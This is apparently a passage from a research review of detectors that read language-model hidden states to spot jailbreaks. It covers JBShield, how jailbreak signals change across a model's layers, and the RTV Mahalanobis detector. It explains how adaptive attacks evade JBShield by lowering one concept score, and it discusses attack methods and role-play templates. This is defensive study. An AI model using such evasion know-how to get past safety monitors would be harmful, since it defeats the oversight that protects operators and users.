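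Puzzler was the exception, with an accuracy of about 0.75 but an F1 below 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a higher false positive rate. The two numbers cannot both come from a balanced test, where an accuracy of 0.75 would guarantee an F1 of at least 0.67. They could come from a test with, for example, 20 Puzzler prompts and 820 harmless ones. If JBShield caught all 20 but also flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, accuracy would be 0.76 and F1 0.16. The dataset has so few Puzzler prompts that the exact figures mean little. Still, a detector with passable accuracy could raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

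Performance was also lower on jailbreaks not tailored to a particular model. The researchers collected 100 prompts from social media that worked on all five models, calibrated JBShield on 30 and tested it on the other 70. Accuracy ranged from 0.79 on Vicuna-13B to 0.88 on Mistral-7B. Because these prompts had already succeeded, they arguably represent the threat to a defender better than prompts generated by an attack with default settings.

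A separate group got considerably worse results. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that the goal and the framing varied separately. The same framing, such as advice to a close friend or a scene in a film, could contain a harmful goal in one prompt and a harmless one in another. On this dataset, JBShield's accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.75 across eight models. Farzam and colleagues were presenting a competing detector trained on this kind of data, so they had no particular reason to get JBShield's best performance. But their test removes a shortcut that the original test allowed, because an elaborate framing no longer implies a harmful request.

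Calibrating on more examples of an attack didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On Mistral-7B, accuracy against PAIR rose from 0.55 with 10 calibration prompts of each kind to 0.84 with 30, then fell to 0.79 with 50. Accuracy against DrAttack fell from 0.87 with 10 to 0.78 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but more data usually reduces overfitting, so chance differences between small calibration sets seem at least as likely an explanation.

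### Harmless requests inside jailbreak templates

The most revealing test in the JBShield paper used AutoDAN, an attack that evolves role-play templates and puts a harmful request inside them. Zhang's group replaced the harmful content in 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content. The jailbreak score should stay high because the template is still there, but the toxic score should drop, so JBShield should not flag the prompt.

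The thresholds mostly classified harmless requests correctly on three models, with an accuracy of 0.97 on Llama-2-7B, 0.94 on Llama-3-8B and 0.91 on Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, accuracy was 0.19. The toxic score caused the errors: of the 850 harmless requests, 692 exceeded the toxic threshold on Mistral-7B and 686 did on Vicuna-13B.

In the main test, JBShield's F1 against AutoDAN was 0.97 on Mistral-7B and 0.99 on Vicuna-13B, but it would also flag about 81% of harmless requests written in the same templates. On these models, it seems to detect AutoDAN largely by its templates. The test's harmless prompts were plain instructions and every prompt with an AutoDAN template was harmful, so a detector that recognised only role-play templates would have done just as well.

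The words associated with the toxic concept fit this explanation on four of the five models. For AutoDAN prompts, "character" ranked first on Mistral-7B, and variants of "list" ranked first on Vicuna-13B. On the two Llama models, the words were about refusal or illegality, such as "Sorry" and "Illegal". The exception is Vicuna-7B, where "character" also ranked first but JBShield handled the refilled templates well. The detector's toxic direction comes from plain harmful prompts, so these word lists are only indirect evidence about it.

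Blocking a harmless prompt written in an AutoDAN template probably matters little, since few ordinary users write such templates and a service might want to block them whatever they contain. But a novelist's legitimate prompt can also contain a long role-play setup, and on Mistral-7B the toxic threshold gives little assurance that JBShield would distinguish such a prompt from a jailbreak.

Text-based detectors make similar mistakes, so reading hidden states is not the cause, though on some models it also fails to solve the problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gave harmless inputs the structure of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. A text classifier trained to detect such attacks flagged 92% of the inputs that began with an imitation of an authoritative instruction and 72% of those wrapped in JSON, a common data format.

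A threshold can also produce more false positives than intended when ordinary prompts differ from the ones used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* covers four other detectors that read model internals, though not JBShield. It set thresholds to give 5% false positives on Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training, and then tested them on prompts from real chatbot users. For one detector, the false positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model, because the real users' prompts scored higher than the Dolly instructions.

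Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but many attacks then went undetected. On Llama-2-7B, the same detector's average detection rate fell from 97% to 57%. JBShield's harmless calibration prompts come from Alpaca, which is more like Dolly than like a chatbot's traffic, so its false positive rate could well rise in the same way.

### Requiring both scores to pass

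A simple example shows what JBShield gains and loses by requiring both scores to pass. Suppose each threshold alone would wrongly pass 10% of legitimate prompts and miss 5% of jailbreaks, and suppose the mistakes are independent. Under the "both" rule, a false alarm requires two mistakes at once, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. But one mistake is enough to miss a jailbreak, so the miss rate becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. Under an "either" rule, in which one high score triggers an alarm, the effects reverse:

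| | One threshold alone | Both must pass | Either may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate prompts flagged | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |

For a service with 1,000 jailbreaks among 1,000,000 prompts, switching from "both" to "either" would catch about 95 more jailbreaks and add about 180,000 false alarms. "Both" is the sensible choice when attacks are rare and not designed to evade the detector.

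JBShield probably gets less from this rule than the example suggests, because often only one threshold rules out many prompts. For plain harmful requests it is the jailbreak threshold, and for harmless prompts it may be the toxic one. If 60% of harmless prompts passed the jailbreak threshold, the "both" rule would reduce a 10% false positive rate only to 6%. The refilled templates are an extreme case because their jailbreak score is meant to be high. The result therefore depends on the toxic score, which was not enough on two models.

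A rule that flags a prompt when either score passes its threshold would not suit JBShield. It would flag every harmless prompt with a high jailbreak score, and every plain harmful request that passes the toxic threshold, which JBShield is designed to leave for the model to refuse.

The calculation of misses is the least reliable part of the example, because it assumes that a jailbreak gets a low score by chance. An attacker who knows the detector can concentrate on whichever score is easier to lower. Lowering that score enough prevents an alarm under the "both" rule, while under the "either" rule the attacker has to lower both scores.

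### When the attacker knows the detector

Zhang's group ran adaptive tests by modifying three existing attack methods to work against JBShield and generating 50 prompts with each method for each model. They report average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%. The first figure does not match their detailed results, which average 3.6% and include an 18% success rate on Vicuna-7B. The rates are still low, and none of the 150 prompts succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

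A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. It is also unclear what these attacks targeted. According to the description, the researchers designed them to get past the mitigation strategy, but the label on the results refers to the detector. Even if a method had no successes in 50 prompts, its true success rate could still be about 6%, and a better method might succeed more often.

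In May 2026, Derya and Sunar reported that up to 53.4% of the adversarial prompts they generated for Llama-3-8B got a harmful answer without triggering JBShield. When they recalibrated JBShield with sets of different sizes, the share ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. Lowering one score was enough to avoid detection, even though the other stayed above its threshold every time.

The "both" rule causes part of this failure, because one of the two scores still exceeded its threshold but the rule raises an alarm only when both do. Adding the scores would let a high score on one measurement make up for a near miss on the other. With both thresholds at 0.5, for example, scores of 0.45 and 0.95 raise no alarm under JBShield's rule, but their sum of 1.4 is well above a combined threshold of 1. An attacker could still evade the summed rule by lowering the first score further, but this would be harder.

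Using only one layer is a separate weakness. It makes each score easier to manipulate, because the detector doesn't check whether a concept looks just as weak or strong a few layers earlier or later. A detector with only a toxic threshold would also have this weakness, although it would have no "both" rule to exploit.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue more broadly that any fixed "safety layer" is a poor choice, because the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts, and because an attacker can move the signs of harm into parts of the network that the detector does not read. But in one of their own tests, reading several layers gave little protection when the detector reduced them to one sum. They tested HiddenDetect, which adds up cosine similarities with a refusal direction over several layers, against attackers who knew how it worked, and its detection rate fell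 almost to zero.

Derya and Sunar attribute JBShield's failure to the combination of using a single layer, using a single direction per concept, and requiring both concept scores to cross their thresholds. Their evidence is strongest for the last of these, since the second score was still high enough to raise an alarm on its own. The single layer's contribution is less clear. Measuring it would require repeating the adaptive test with each concept read at several layers, while keeping JBShield's two concepts and its rule unchanged.

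## How do jailbreak prompts differ from other prompts as they pass through the layers?

Reading more layers can help a detector only if they contain information missing from the layer it already reads. Several groups have looked for such information by tracking prompts from a model's first layer to its last. The hidden states of jailbreak prompts seem to change across layers in an unusual way, but the studies disagree about how, and part of what they measured probably reflects how jailbreaks are written more than their harmful content.

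### Early, middle and late layers

In an early study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from normal ones using the last token's hidden state at each layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reasoned that if a weak classifier succeeds, the model must already have largely separated the two kinds of prompt. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and passed 95% within a few more layers.

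Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same accuracy as chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to distinguish ethical from unethical requests during their initial training on large amounts of text, and that safety training acts on later layers. To examine these later layers, they used the model's output matrix to translate hidden states into words. In roughly layers 16 to 24 of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, normal prompts gave words such as "glad" and "sure", while malicious ones gave words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The base version showed no such contrast. In the chat version's last layers, these words turned into the opening of an answer or a refusal.

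On this account, early layers detect that a request is malicious, middle layers link it to a negative reaction, and late layers turn that reaction into words. Jailbreaks disrupt the link but leave the early stage intact. For example, the middle-layer words for successful jailbreaks included "Sure" and "Step".

Zhou and colleagues imitated this disturbance by replacing one middle-layer hidden state of a malicious prompt with the average from five normal prompts. Vicuna-7B then answered 79% of malicious requests instead of 11%, and Llama-3-8B answered 24% instead of 0.2%. Llama-2-7B still refused 98%. The middle-layer state therefore influences the reply in some models. But the replacement also overwrites whatever the early layers contributed at that token, so the experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks work by breaking a link between the stages.

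The claim about early layers rests on the classifiers' accuracy, but another test in the same paper makes that accuracy much weaker evidence. The malicious prompts came from published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each wrote half of the normal ones. When the researchers trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, average accuracy was about 95%. With randomly assigned labels, it was close to chance in most models, so the classifiers had found real differences between two sets of harmless prompts on similar topics rather than memorising the data. Length may have been one of these differences, since Claude's prompts averaged 14 tokens and GPT-4's 10. A classifier that separates benchmark prompts from AI-written ones could be relying on such differences too.

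The evidence that early layers distinguish jailbreaks from other prompts has the same problem. By layer 5, the classifiers could sort prompts into jailbreak, malicious and normal with at least 97% accuracy on all ten models tested. But they were trained and tested on the same three attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception (which places a request inside nested stories), so they could have learned to recognise a strange suffix or a story without detecting harm.

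*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training probes only on safe and harmful prompts and then applying them to jailbreaks. Across five models and seven attack methods, jailbreaks shifted hidden states towards those of safe prompts. This is compatible with Zhou's result, because a prompt can be easy to recognise as a jailbreak and still look less harmful than the plain request inside it.

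### Which layer separates jailbreaks best?

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, compared layers in two models. GPT-J is a 28-layer transformer, and Mamba-2 has 64 layers that pass information between tokens by updating a running state instead of using attention. In each layer, they read the component that mixes information between tokens and the layer's later output. They used 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, all from a public dataset of jailbreak and benign prompts.

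At one layer, each prompt gives a table of numbers with a row for every token and a column for every coordinate of the hidden state. Stacking the tables of all the prompts gives a three-dimensional block, called a tensor. Tensor decomposition approximates this block as the sum of a few simple patterns:

$$X_{ptk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{pr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

Here $X_{ptk}$ is the number for prompt $p$, token $t$ and coordinate $k$. Each of the $R$ patterns has one weight per prompt ($a$), one per token position ($b$) and one per coordinate ($c$). Suppose a pattern has weights 1 and 3 for two prompts, 2 for a token position and 5 for a coordinate. At that position and coordinate, it contributes 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 to the first prompt and 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 to the second, so it is three times as strong in the second. Kadali and Papalexakis kept only the prompt weights, which reduce each prompt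 to a short list of pattern strengths, and trained ordinary classifiers on them.

These are the F1 scores for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees:

| Layers read (GPT-J; Mamba-2) | GPT-J, attention | GPT-J, layer output | Mamba-2, mixer | Mamba-2, block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (4, 5; 6, 7) | 0.845, 0.804 | 0.675, 0.700 | 0.785, 0.790 | 0.755, 0.770 |
| Middle (15, 16; 31, 32) | 0.900, 0.925 | 0.696, 0.700 | 0.930, 0.935 | 0.860, 0.835 |
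| Final (26, 27; 62, 63) | 0.945, 0.901 | 0.792, 0.904 | 0.802, 0.815 | 0.867, 0.827 |

The best layer depends on both the model and the component. GPT-J's attention was most informative near the end, while Mamba-2's mixer, its counterpart to attention, peaked in the middle and then got worse. GPT-J's layer outputs were of little use until the last layer, compared with the F1 of 0.67 that flagging every prompt in a balanced test would give. With so few prompts, a gap of two or three points between neighbouring layers could easily be chance, but the fall from 0.935 to 0.802 in Mamba-2's mixer is less likely to be.

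The depth at which jailbreak information seems to appear also depends partly on the classifier used to detect it. On GPT-J's attention, a linear classifier scored 0.771 at all six layers. On GPT-J's layer outputs, the same type of classifier scored 0.529 at layer 4 and 0.933 at layer 27.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) extended the method to every layer of eight models, including base models, versions trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, whose safety behaviour had been removed. Jailbreak and benign prompts became reliably separable in early layers, whether or not a model had safety training.

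This consistency is a reason for caution, because GPT-J has no safety training and a conflict between refusal and jailbreak can't explain the separation there. The jailbreaks in the dataset are mostly persona instructions, role-play and orders to ignore the rules, which differ from ordinary requests in length and wording. A classifier that recognised this kind of text would score well using the hidden states of any competent language model.

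### Skipping the suspicious layers

The 2026 study also tested skipping layers as a way to stop jailbreaks. At every layer of the abliterated Llama, a classifier estimated the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak, and the model skipped any layer where this exceeded 0.7. In a test on 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts, skipping layer outputs stopped 78 of the jailbreaks, and 94 of the benign prompts still got a proper answer. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks, and 92 benign prompts still got a proper answer.

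The test doesn't establish that the jailbreaks took effect in the skipped layers. Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent text as a successful defence, and skipping enough layers would make any model's output incoherent. The 94 intact benign answers don't rule out this explanation, because benign prompts should trigger less skipping. A useful control would have skipped the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same jailbreaks. It would also help to know how many of the 100 jailbreaks produced a harmful answer with no layers skipped.

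Kadali and Papalexakis say that high separability at a layer doesn't show that the layer causes a jailbreak. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that survived were persona prompts that kept repeating their instructions. Kadali and Papalexakis also point out that an attack could escape by spreading its influence across layers so that none crosses the threshold. This supports considering layers together, though adding up the probabilities might be enough.

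### A signal that peaks and then falls

In an exploratory study of Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) measured how one signal changes over all 80 layers. Each test used three prompts: a base prompt, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase of the base. With $d$ for cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity, the signal at layer $\ell$ was:

$$s_\ell = d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

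Subtracting the second distance removes the difference that rewording alone would produce. Hoffend took the hidden states at a single space added after the prompt.

For ordinary harmful prompts, the signal grew through most of the network, peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6 to 13% by the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked earlier, at layer 66, and then fell by 51%. The study used 300 sets of three prompts in five categories, so only 60 sets contained jailbreaks.

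Hoffend suggests that late layers might override a recognition of harm, but lists several other explanations. One is that the model may process the fake system tags and role-play instructions in jailbreak prompts differently, regardless of what the prompts ask for. The study had no harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting to test this. Hoffend also cautions that the study covered only one model and that its correlational results don't establish a cause.

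The two curves are also hard to compare because the jailbreak pairs seem to be built differently from the others. In the jailbreak example that Hoffend prints, the base prompt is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant is the same question after a fake system message telling the model to ignore its guidelines. The request is identical, so the distance between the two prompts reflects the added message. In the other categories, the base is harmless and the variant is harmful. If the remaining jailbreak sets follow the example, a falling signal means that the versions of a request with and without the jailbreak text became more alike near the output. One possible reason is that the model was about to refuse both.

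Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran the missing control by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and putting both into the same role-play wrapper. They then compared the average difference between the harmful and harmless wrapped prompts with the same difference for the unwrapped requests. In this comparison, a value of 1 means the wrapper left the original difference at full strength, and 0 means none of it remained.

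In the late layers of three models, when the wrapper had overturned a refusal, the value was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the value at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The wrapper was the same on both sides of each comparison, so unusual formatting alone can't produce these differences. They also suggest that whether the signal appears to fade with depth depends heavily on which token one reads.

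Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back at the template tokens. At the best settings, the models refused every request that they had refused without the wrapper but answered with it. The settings were chosen on the same requests, so the 100% refusal rate is probably too optimistic. In separate tests on held-out requests, changes meant to undo the role-play scenario also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 87 for Gemma-2-9B. The states near the reply affect refusal, but these changes seem to make the models refuse more in general.

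In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of individual tokens by copying hidden states from a prompt such as "How to make a bomb?" into the model while it processed "How to make a cake?" and checking whether it refused the harmless question. Across 40 pairs of prompts, copying was most effective at causing refusal in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect was weaker at the last token, which most detectors use. This matters for GCG in particular because its suffix comes after the request and can't alter the hidden states of earlier tokens, whereas a role-play introduction placed before the request can.

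Other studies have found late changes, but not always in the same direction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared AutoDAN prompts with their nearest neighbours among known harmful and harmless prompts. The AutoDAN prompts were closer to the harmful ones around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. Derya and Sunar describe attack prompts that are close to neutral at layer 18 but look more harmful by layer 32. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that signals based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, peak between 50% and 85% of the way through the model and decline sharply at the last layer.

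In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that scores for harmful prompts rose steadily with depth in four models, with no late decline, while scores for harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. Jailbreaks began to stand out around layer 7, and their scores rose in 83% of layer-to-layer steps.

No single curve across the layers describes all jailbreaks under every measure. The results may differ because the studies used different methods. Mohammad and Bayazıt computed the direction at each layer that best separated harmful training prompts from safe ones. A score based on these directions can keep rising as long as anything makes the two groups easier to separate, even while the tendency to refuse weakens. Hoffend measured distances between related prompts, and Zhang and Zhao's group looked at neighbours. Derya and Sunar used prompts from an attack that targeted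 layer 18.

### From average curves to individual prompts

Even a reliable difference between average curves may be of little use to a detector, which has to judge one prompt at a time. Hoffend's study used 60 jailbreaks and 240 other prompts. If the jailbreaks' average score were higher by half a within-group standard deviation, the difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error and unlikely to arise by chance. But if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be only 0.64, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 13% of jailbreaks.

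An average can also have a shape that no individual prompt has. If half the jailbreaks lost all their signal in the late layers and the other half lost none, the average would fall by 50%. Hoffend's results give some idea of the variation. In 286 of the 300 sets, the average signal after layer 50 was clearly higher than the average up to layer 20. Even if all 14 exceptions were jailbreaks, 46 of the 60 jailbreak sets would share this pattern with the ordinary harmful prompts.

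The F1 scores from the tensor studies are based on individual prompts, so they are better evidence that a detector could work. But each score comes from a single layer. The scores show that some layers are more informative than others, which is a reason to choose the layer carefully, but they don't show whether combining layers would work better.

Whether detecting a jailbreak requires more than one layer depends on the combination of its scores across layers. Suppose harmless prompts score about 1 at both a middle and a late layer, and ordinary harmful prompts score about 5 at both. A jailbreak that scores 5 at the middle layer and 1 at the late layer matches the harmful prompts at the first and the harmless prompts at the second. No rule that uses only one of these layers can distinguish it from all other prompts, but a rule that uses both can. If the jailbreak instead scored 3 at the late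 layer, where no other prompt does, that layer alone would be enough.

Hoffend's curves are compatible with both cases. When a signal peaks at layer 66 and then falls by half, it might be worth monitoring the fall, or reading layer 66 alone might be enough.

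## How does a detector judge a whole layer profile?

A detector that uses several layers together needs a way to tell which combinations of scores are ordinary. Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones to define what is ordinary, and flags any prompt whose layer profile fits neither group. They presented RTV in May 2026, in the same paper as their attack on JBShield, and got the idea for it from the attack prompts.

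### Fifteen readings

After Derya and Sunar made prompts that evaded JBShield, they looked for traces of them elsewhere in Llama-3-8B. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to compute one refusal direction at layer 18 and another at layer 32, the model's last. At each of these two layers, they then measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's hidden states and that layer's refusal direction.

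On average, harmless and harmful prompts were on opposite sides of zero at both layers, with small exceptions among harmless prompts at layer 32. The evasive prompts were close to zero at layer 18, between the two groups, but had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. Derya and Sunar explain this shift by saying that an attacker can adjust the hidden states at one layer but has little control over what later layers do with them.

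RTV describes this pattern with 15 numbers. At layers 18, 25 and 32, it takes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state of each of the last five tokens:

$$F_{\ell,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_\ell,\; h_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction at layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell^{(p)}(x)$ is the hidden state of the token at position $p$ after that layer. The 15 hidden states together contain 61,440 numbers, so RTV discards nearly everything except their alignment with refusal.

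Derya and Sunar chose layer 18 because removing the refusal direction there made the model's answers much less safe, as it did for all layers from 17 to 22. They chose layer 32 because the evasive prompts looked more harmful there, and layer 25 to fill the gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' objection to fixed safety layers applies to both RTV and JBShield.

RTV reads the last five tokens because a suffix should affect later tokens more directly than earlier ones, so the earlier ones should retain some information about the unaltered request. This is doubtful for GCG, whose suffixes are typically about 20 tokens long, so all of the last five tokens belong to the suffix or come after it. Llama-3-8B's chat template also adds exactly five tokens after the user's text. If the prompt includes the template, RTV reads only template tokens, whose hidden states reflect, to a fair extent, whether the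 model is about to refuse.

### Distance from an ordinary profile

To judge the 15 numbers together, RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, after working on how to compare skulls from their measurements. For a single measurement, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also takes into account which measurements normally rise and fall together:

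$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f-\mu)}$$

Here $f$ is the prompt's profile and $\mu$ is the mean profile of a group. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each measurement varies within the group and how closely each pair moves together. Its inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, gives more weight to departures from the mean that are rare in the group than to common ones.

Suppose a detector reads only two layers. Harmless prompts score 0.20 on average at each layer, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the correlation between the layers is 0.9, so a harmless prompt that scores high at one layer nearly always scores high at the other. Consider two prompts with the profiles (0.26, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.14). All four scores are 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, so a detector that checked each layer separately would treat the prompts alike. The Mahalanobis distance takes the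 correlation into account, and it is 1.23 for the first prompt and 5.37 for the second.

The difference arises because harmless prompts vary more in the average of the two scores than in the gap between them. Among harmless prompts, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0487. The profile (0.26, 0.26) has an average 0.06 above the harmless mean and no gap, so its distance is 0.06 / 0.0487 = 1.23. The gap has a standard deviation of only 0.02236, because the scores usually rise and fall together. The profile (0.26, 0.14) has an average equal to the harmless mean but a gap of 0.12, so its distance is 0.12 / 0.02236 = 5.37. If the scores are normally distributed, about 47% of harmless prompts are farther from the mean than (0.26, 0.26), but fewer than one in a million are farther than (0.26, 0.14).

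Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance to find images unlike those a classifier was trained on. They computed a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scored each new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. They tested this by showing pictures of house numbers to a network trained to classify small photographs of objects and animals. Using the distance at the network's final features, they detected 54.5% of the house numbers while accepting 95% of the ordinary photographs. Combining the distances from all layers raised the detection rate to 91.5%.

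That is a large gain from reading more layers. However, Lee and colleagues measured a distance at each layer and added the distances with learned weights, and such a sum can't separate the two profiles in the example because each layer's distance is 1.2 in both. RTV puts the scores from all its layers into one list before it measures the distance, so a disagreement between layers affects the distance even when every score is unremarkable by itself.

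Evidence from other networks gives some support for measuring such disagreements. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that directions with little variation help to detect outliers, even though they may carry little information about an input's class. In the example, the gap between layers is such a direction, because it varies least among ordinary prompts.

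### Estimating what is ordinary

RTV needs a mean and a covariance matrix for harmless prompts, and a separate mean and covariance matrix for harmful prompts. A covariance matrix for 15 measurements contains 15 variances and 105 covariances, which Derya and Sunar estimate from 100 prompts per group. Some of these estimates will be wrong by chance, and inverting the matrix can magnify the errors. If the calibration prompts happen to vary little in some combination of scores, RTV will divide by a number that is too small, and an ordinary prompt may appear extreme.

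RTV reduces this problem with a method from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. Their method, a form of shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the estimated matrix $S$ and a much simpler one, in which all variances are equal and all correlations are zero:

$$\Sigma^* = \lambda\, m I + (1-\lambda)\, S$$

Here $m$ is the average of the estimated variances, $I$ is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The estimated matrix is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. Shrinking it toward $mI$ makes it vary less from sample to sample but adds bias, because $mI$ is usually wrong. Ledoit and Wolf derived a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data, so that noisier estimates get more shrinkage.

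In the two-layer example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would leave the variances unchanged and lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.81. The distance of (0.26, 0.26) would rise only from 1.23 to 1.26, but the distance of (0.26, 0.14) would fall from 5.37 to 3.89. Shrinkage therefore reduces false alarms caused by a small calibration set, but it makes real disagreement between layers harder to detect.

For a new prompt, RTV computes the distance to each group's mean, using that group's own covariance matrix, and keeps the smaller distance as the prompt's score:

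$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

The detector flags the prompt if this score exceeds a threshold. Derya and Sunar set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of all 200 calibration prompts, harmless and harmful together, so about 10 of them score above it. The intended false positive rate is 5%.

Because RTV keeps the smaller distance, it can flag prompts that lie between the two groups. Suppose harmful prompts in the example average 0.50 at both layers, with the same spread and correlation as harmless ones. A prompt at (0.35, 0.35) is then 3.08 from either mean, farther out than about 99% of the prompts in each group. A rule that flagged every prompt above a set score could catch this one only by also flagging nearly all plain harmful requests.

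But the two layers agree perfectly in this profile. Either layer alone would identify the prompt as odd, because 0.35 is three standard deviations from both means. RTV can therefore raise an alarm because the layers disagree, or only because the prompt falls between the groups at every layer. The evasive prompts that motivated RTV were already between the groups at layer 18, and that layer alone was enough to detect almost 98% of them. So the advantage over JBShield may come largely from a rule that can detect an intermediate score.

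### Results on the evasive prompts

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and 164 of the prompts they had made to evade JBShield. RTV's AUROC was 0.995. The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts and 7.1 for the evasive ones. At a 5% false positive rate, RTV flagged all 164 evasive prompts. At 1%, it flagged 133 (81%).

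These are strong results for a detector that needs no jailbreak examples for calibration. They also varied little across five random choices of calibration prompts, with a mean AUROC of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.003. RTV still flagged all 164 when calibrated on only 20 prompts from each group, but flagged 79% with 10 from each group. This drop is expected because 10 prompts are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 15 measurements without shrinkage.

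The false positive rates are less informative. In the test of different calibration sizes, Derya and Sunar adjusted the threshold to give 5% false positives on the test prompts themselves, so every size has exactly 10 false alarms out of 200. A service would have to set the threshold on its calibration prompts. As with JBShield, new prompts will probably fit the groups less well than the calibration prompts do, so more than 5% of legitimate prompts could trigger an alarm.

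With 100 calibration prompts per group, RTV wrongly flagged 7% of harmless prompts and 3% of harmful ones. Most of a service's users send harmless prompts, so the rate they experience would be closer to 7%. At the stricter setting, a 1% false positive rate on 200 prompts is two prompts, so the 81% detection rate depends heavily on the few legitimate prompts that happened to look strangest. A test of this size can't show how RTV would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

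RTV also has an advantage on the evasive prompts, because Derya and Sunar designed it after studying this kind of prompt and included the layer where their main attack had altered the hidden states. RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration, but jailbreaks influenced its design. It is also unclear how Derya and Sunar selected the 164 prompts. They describe these as all the prompts produced by several versions of their attack, but the versions they list produced 463.

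The usual justification for the Mahalanobis distance assumes that each group is normally distributed. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the internal features of classifiers can violate this assumption, and that variation in the length of the feature vectors is a major cause of poor detection. RTV partly avoids these problems by using cosines, which ignore length. Derya and Sunar argue that their 15 cosines also fit the assumption better than raw hidden states do, citing a two-dimensional plot in which the groups look roughly elliptical.

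Such a plot can't show how 15 measurements vary together, and the scores differ somewhat from what a normal distribution predicts. With 15 normally distributed measurements and a known covariance matrix, half of all prompts would be within 3.8 of their group's mean, and 95% would be within 5.0. For RTV, the figures are 2.7 and 4.7, so the median is much lower than expected but the 95th percentile is only slightly lower. Shrinkage could explain this, because it lowers distances, but so could groups with more extreme members than a normal distribution would have. A percentile threshold works either way, though distance may not be the best way to rank prompts by how suspicious they are.

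### Results on standard attacks

Derya and Sunar also ran RTV, without recalibrating it, on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the JBShield tests. They compared the results with the accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues had published for JBShield on the same model. The last column below gives the success rate that Zhang's group measured for each attack on Llama-3-8B with no defence.

| Attack | RTV, share flagged | JBShield, published accuracy | Attack success with no defence |
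|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared on social media | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| GCG | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| AutoDAN | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| PAIR | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| DrAttack | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Zulu | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Base64 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

RTV flagged every prompt from five of the nine attacks. It did better than JBShield on five attacks, by one to five points, and worse on three, by 10 to 25 points. Its average was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for JBShield. But JBShield had the considerable advantage of 30 calibration prompts from each attack, while RTV used the same settings for all nine, without examples from any of them.

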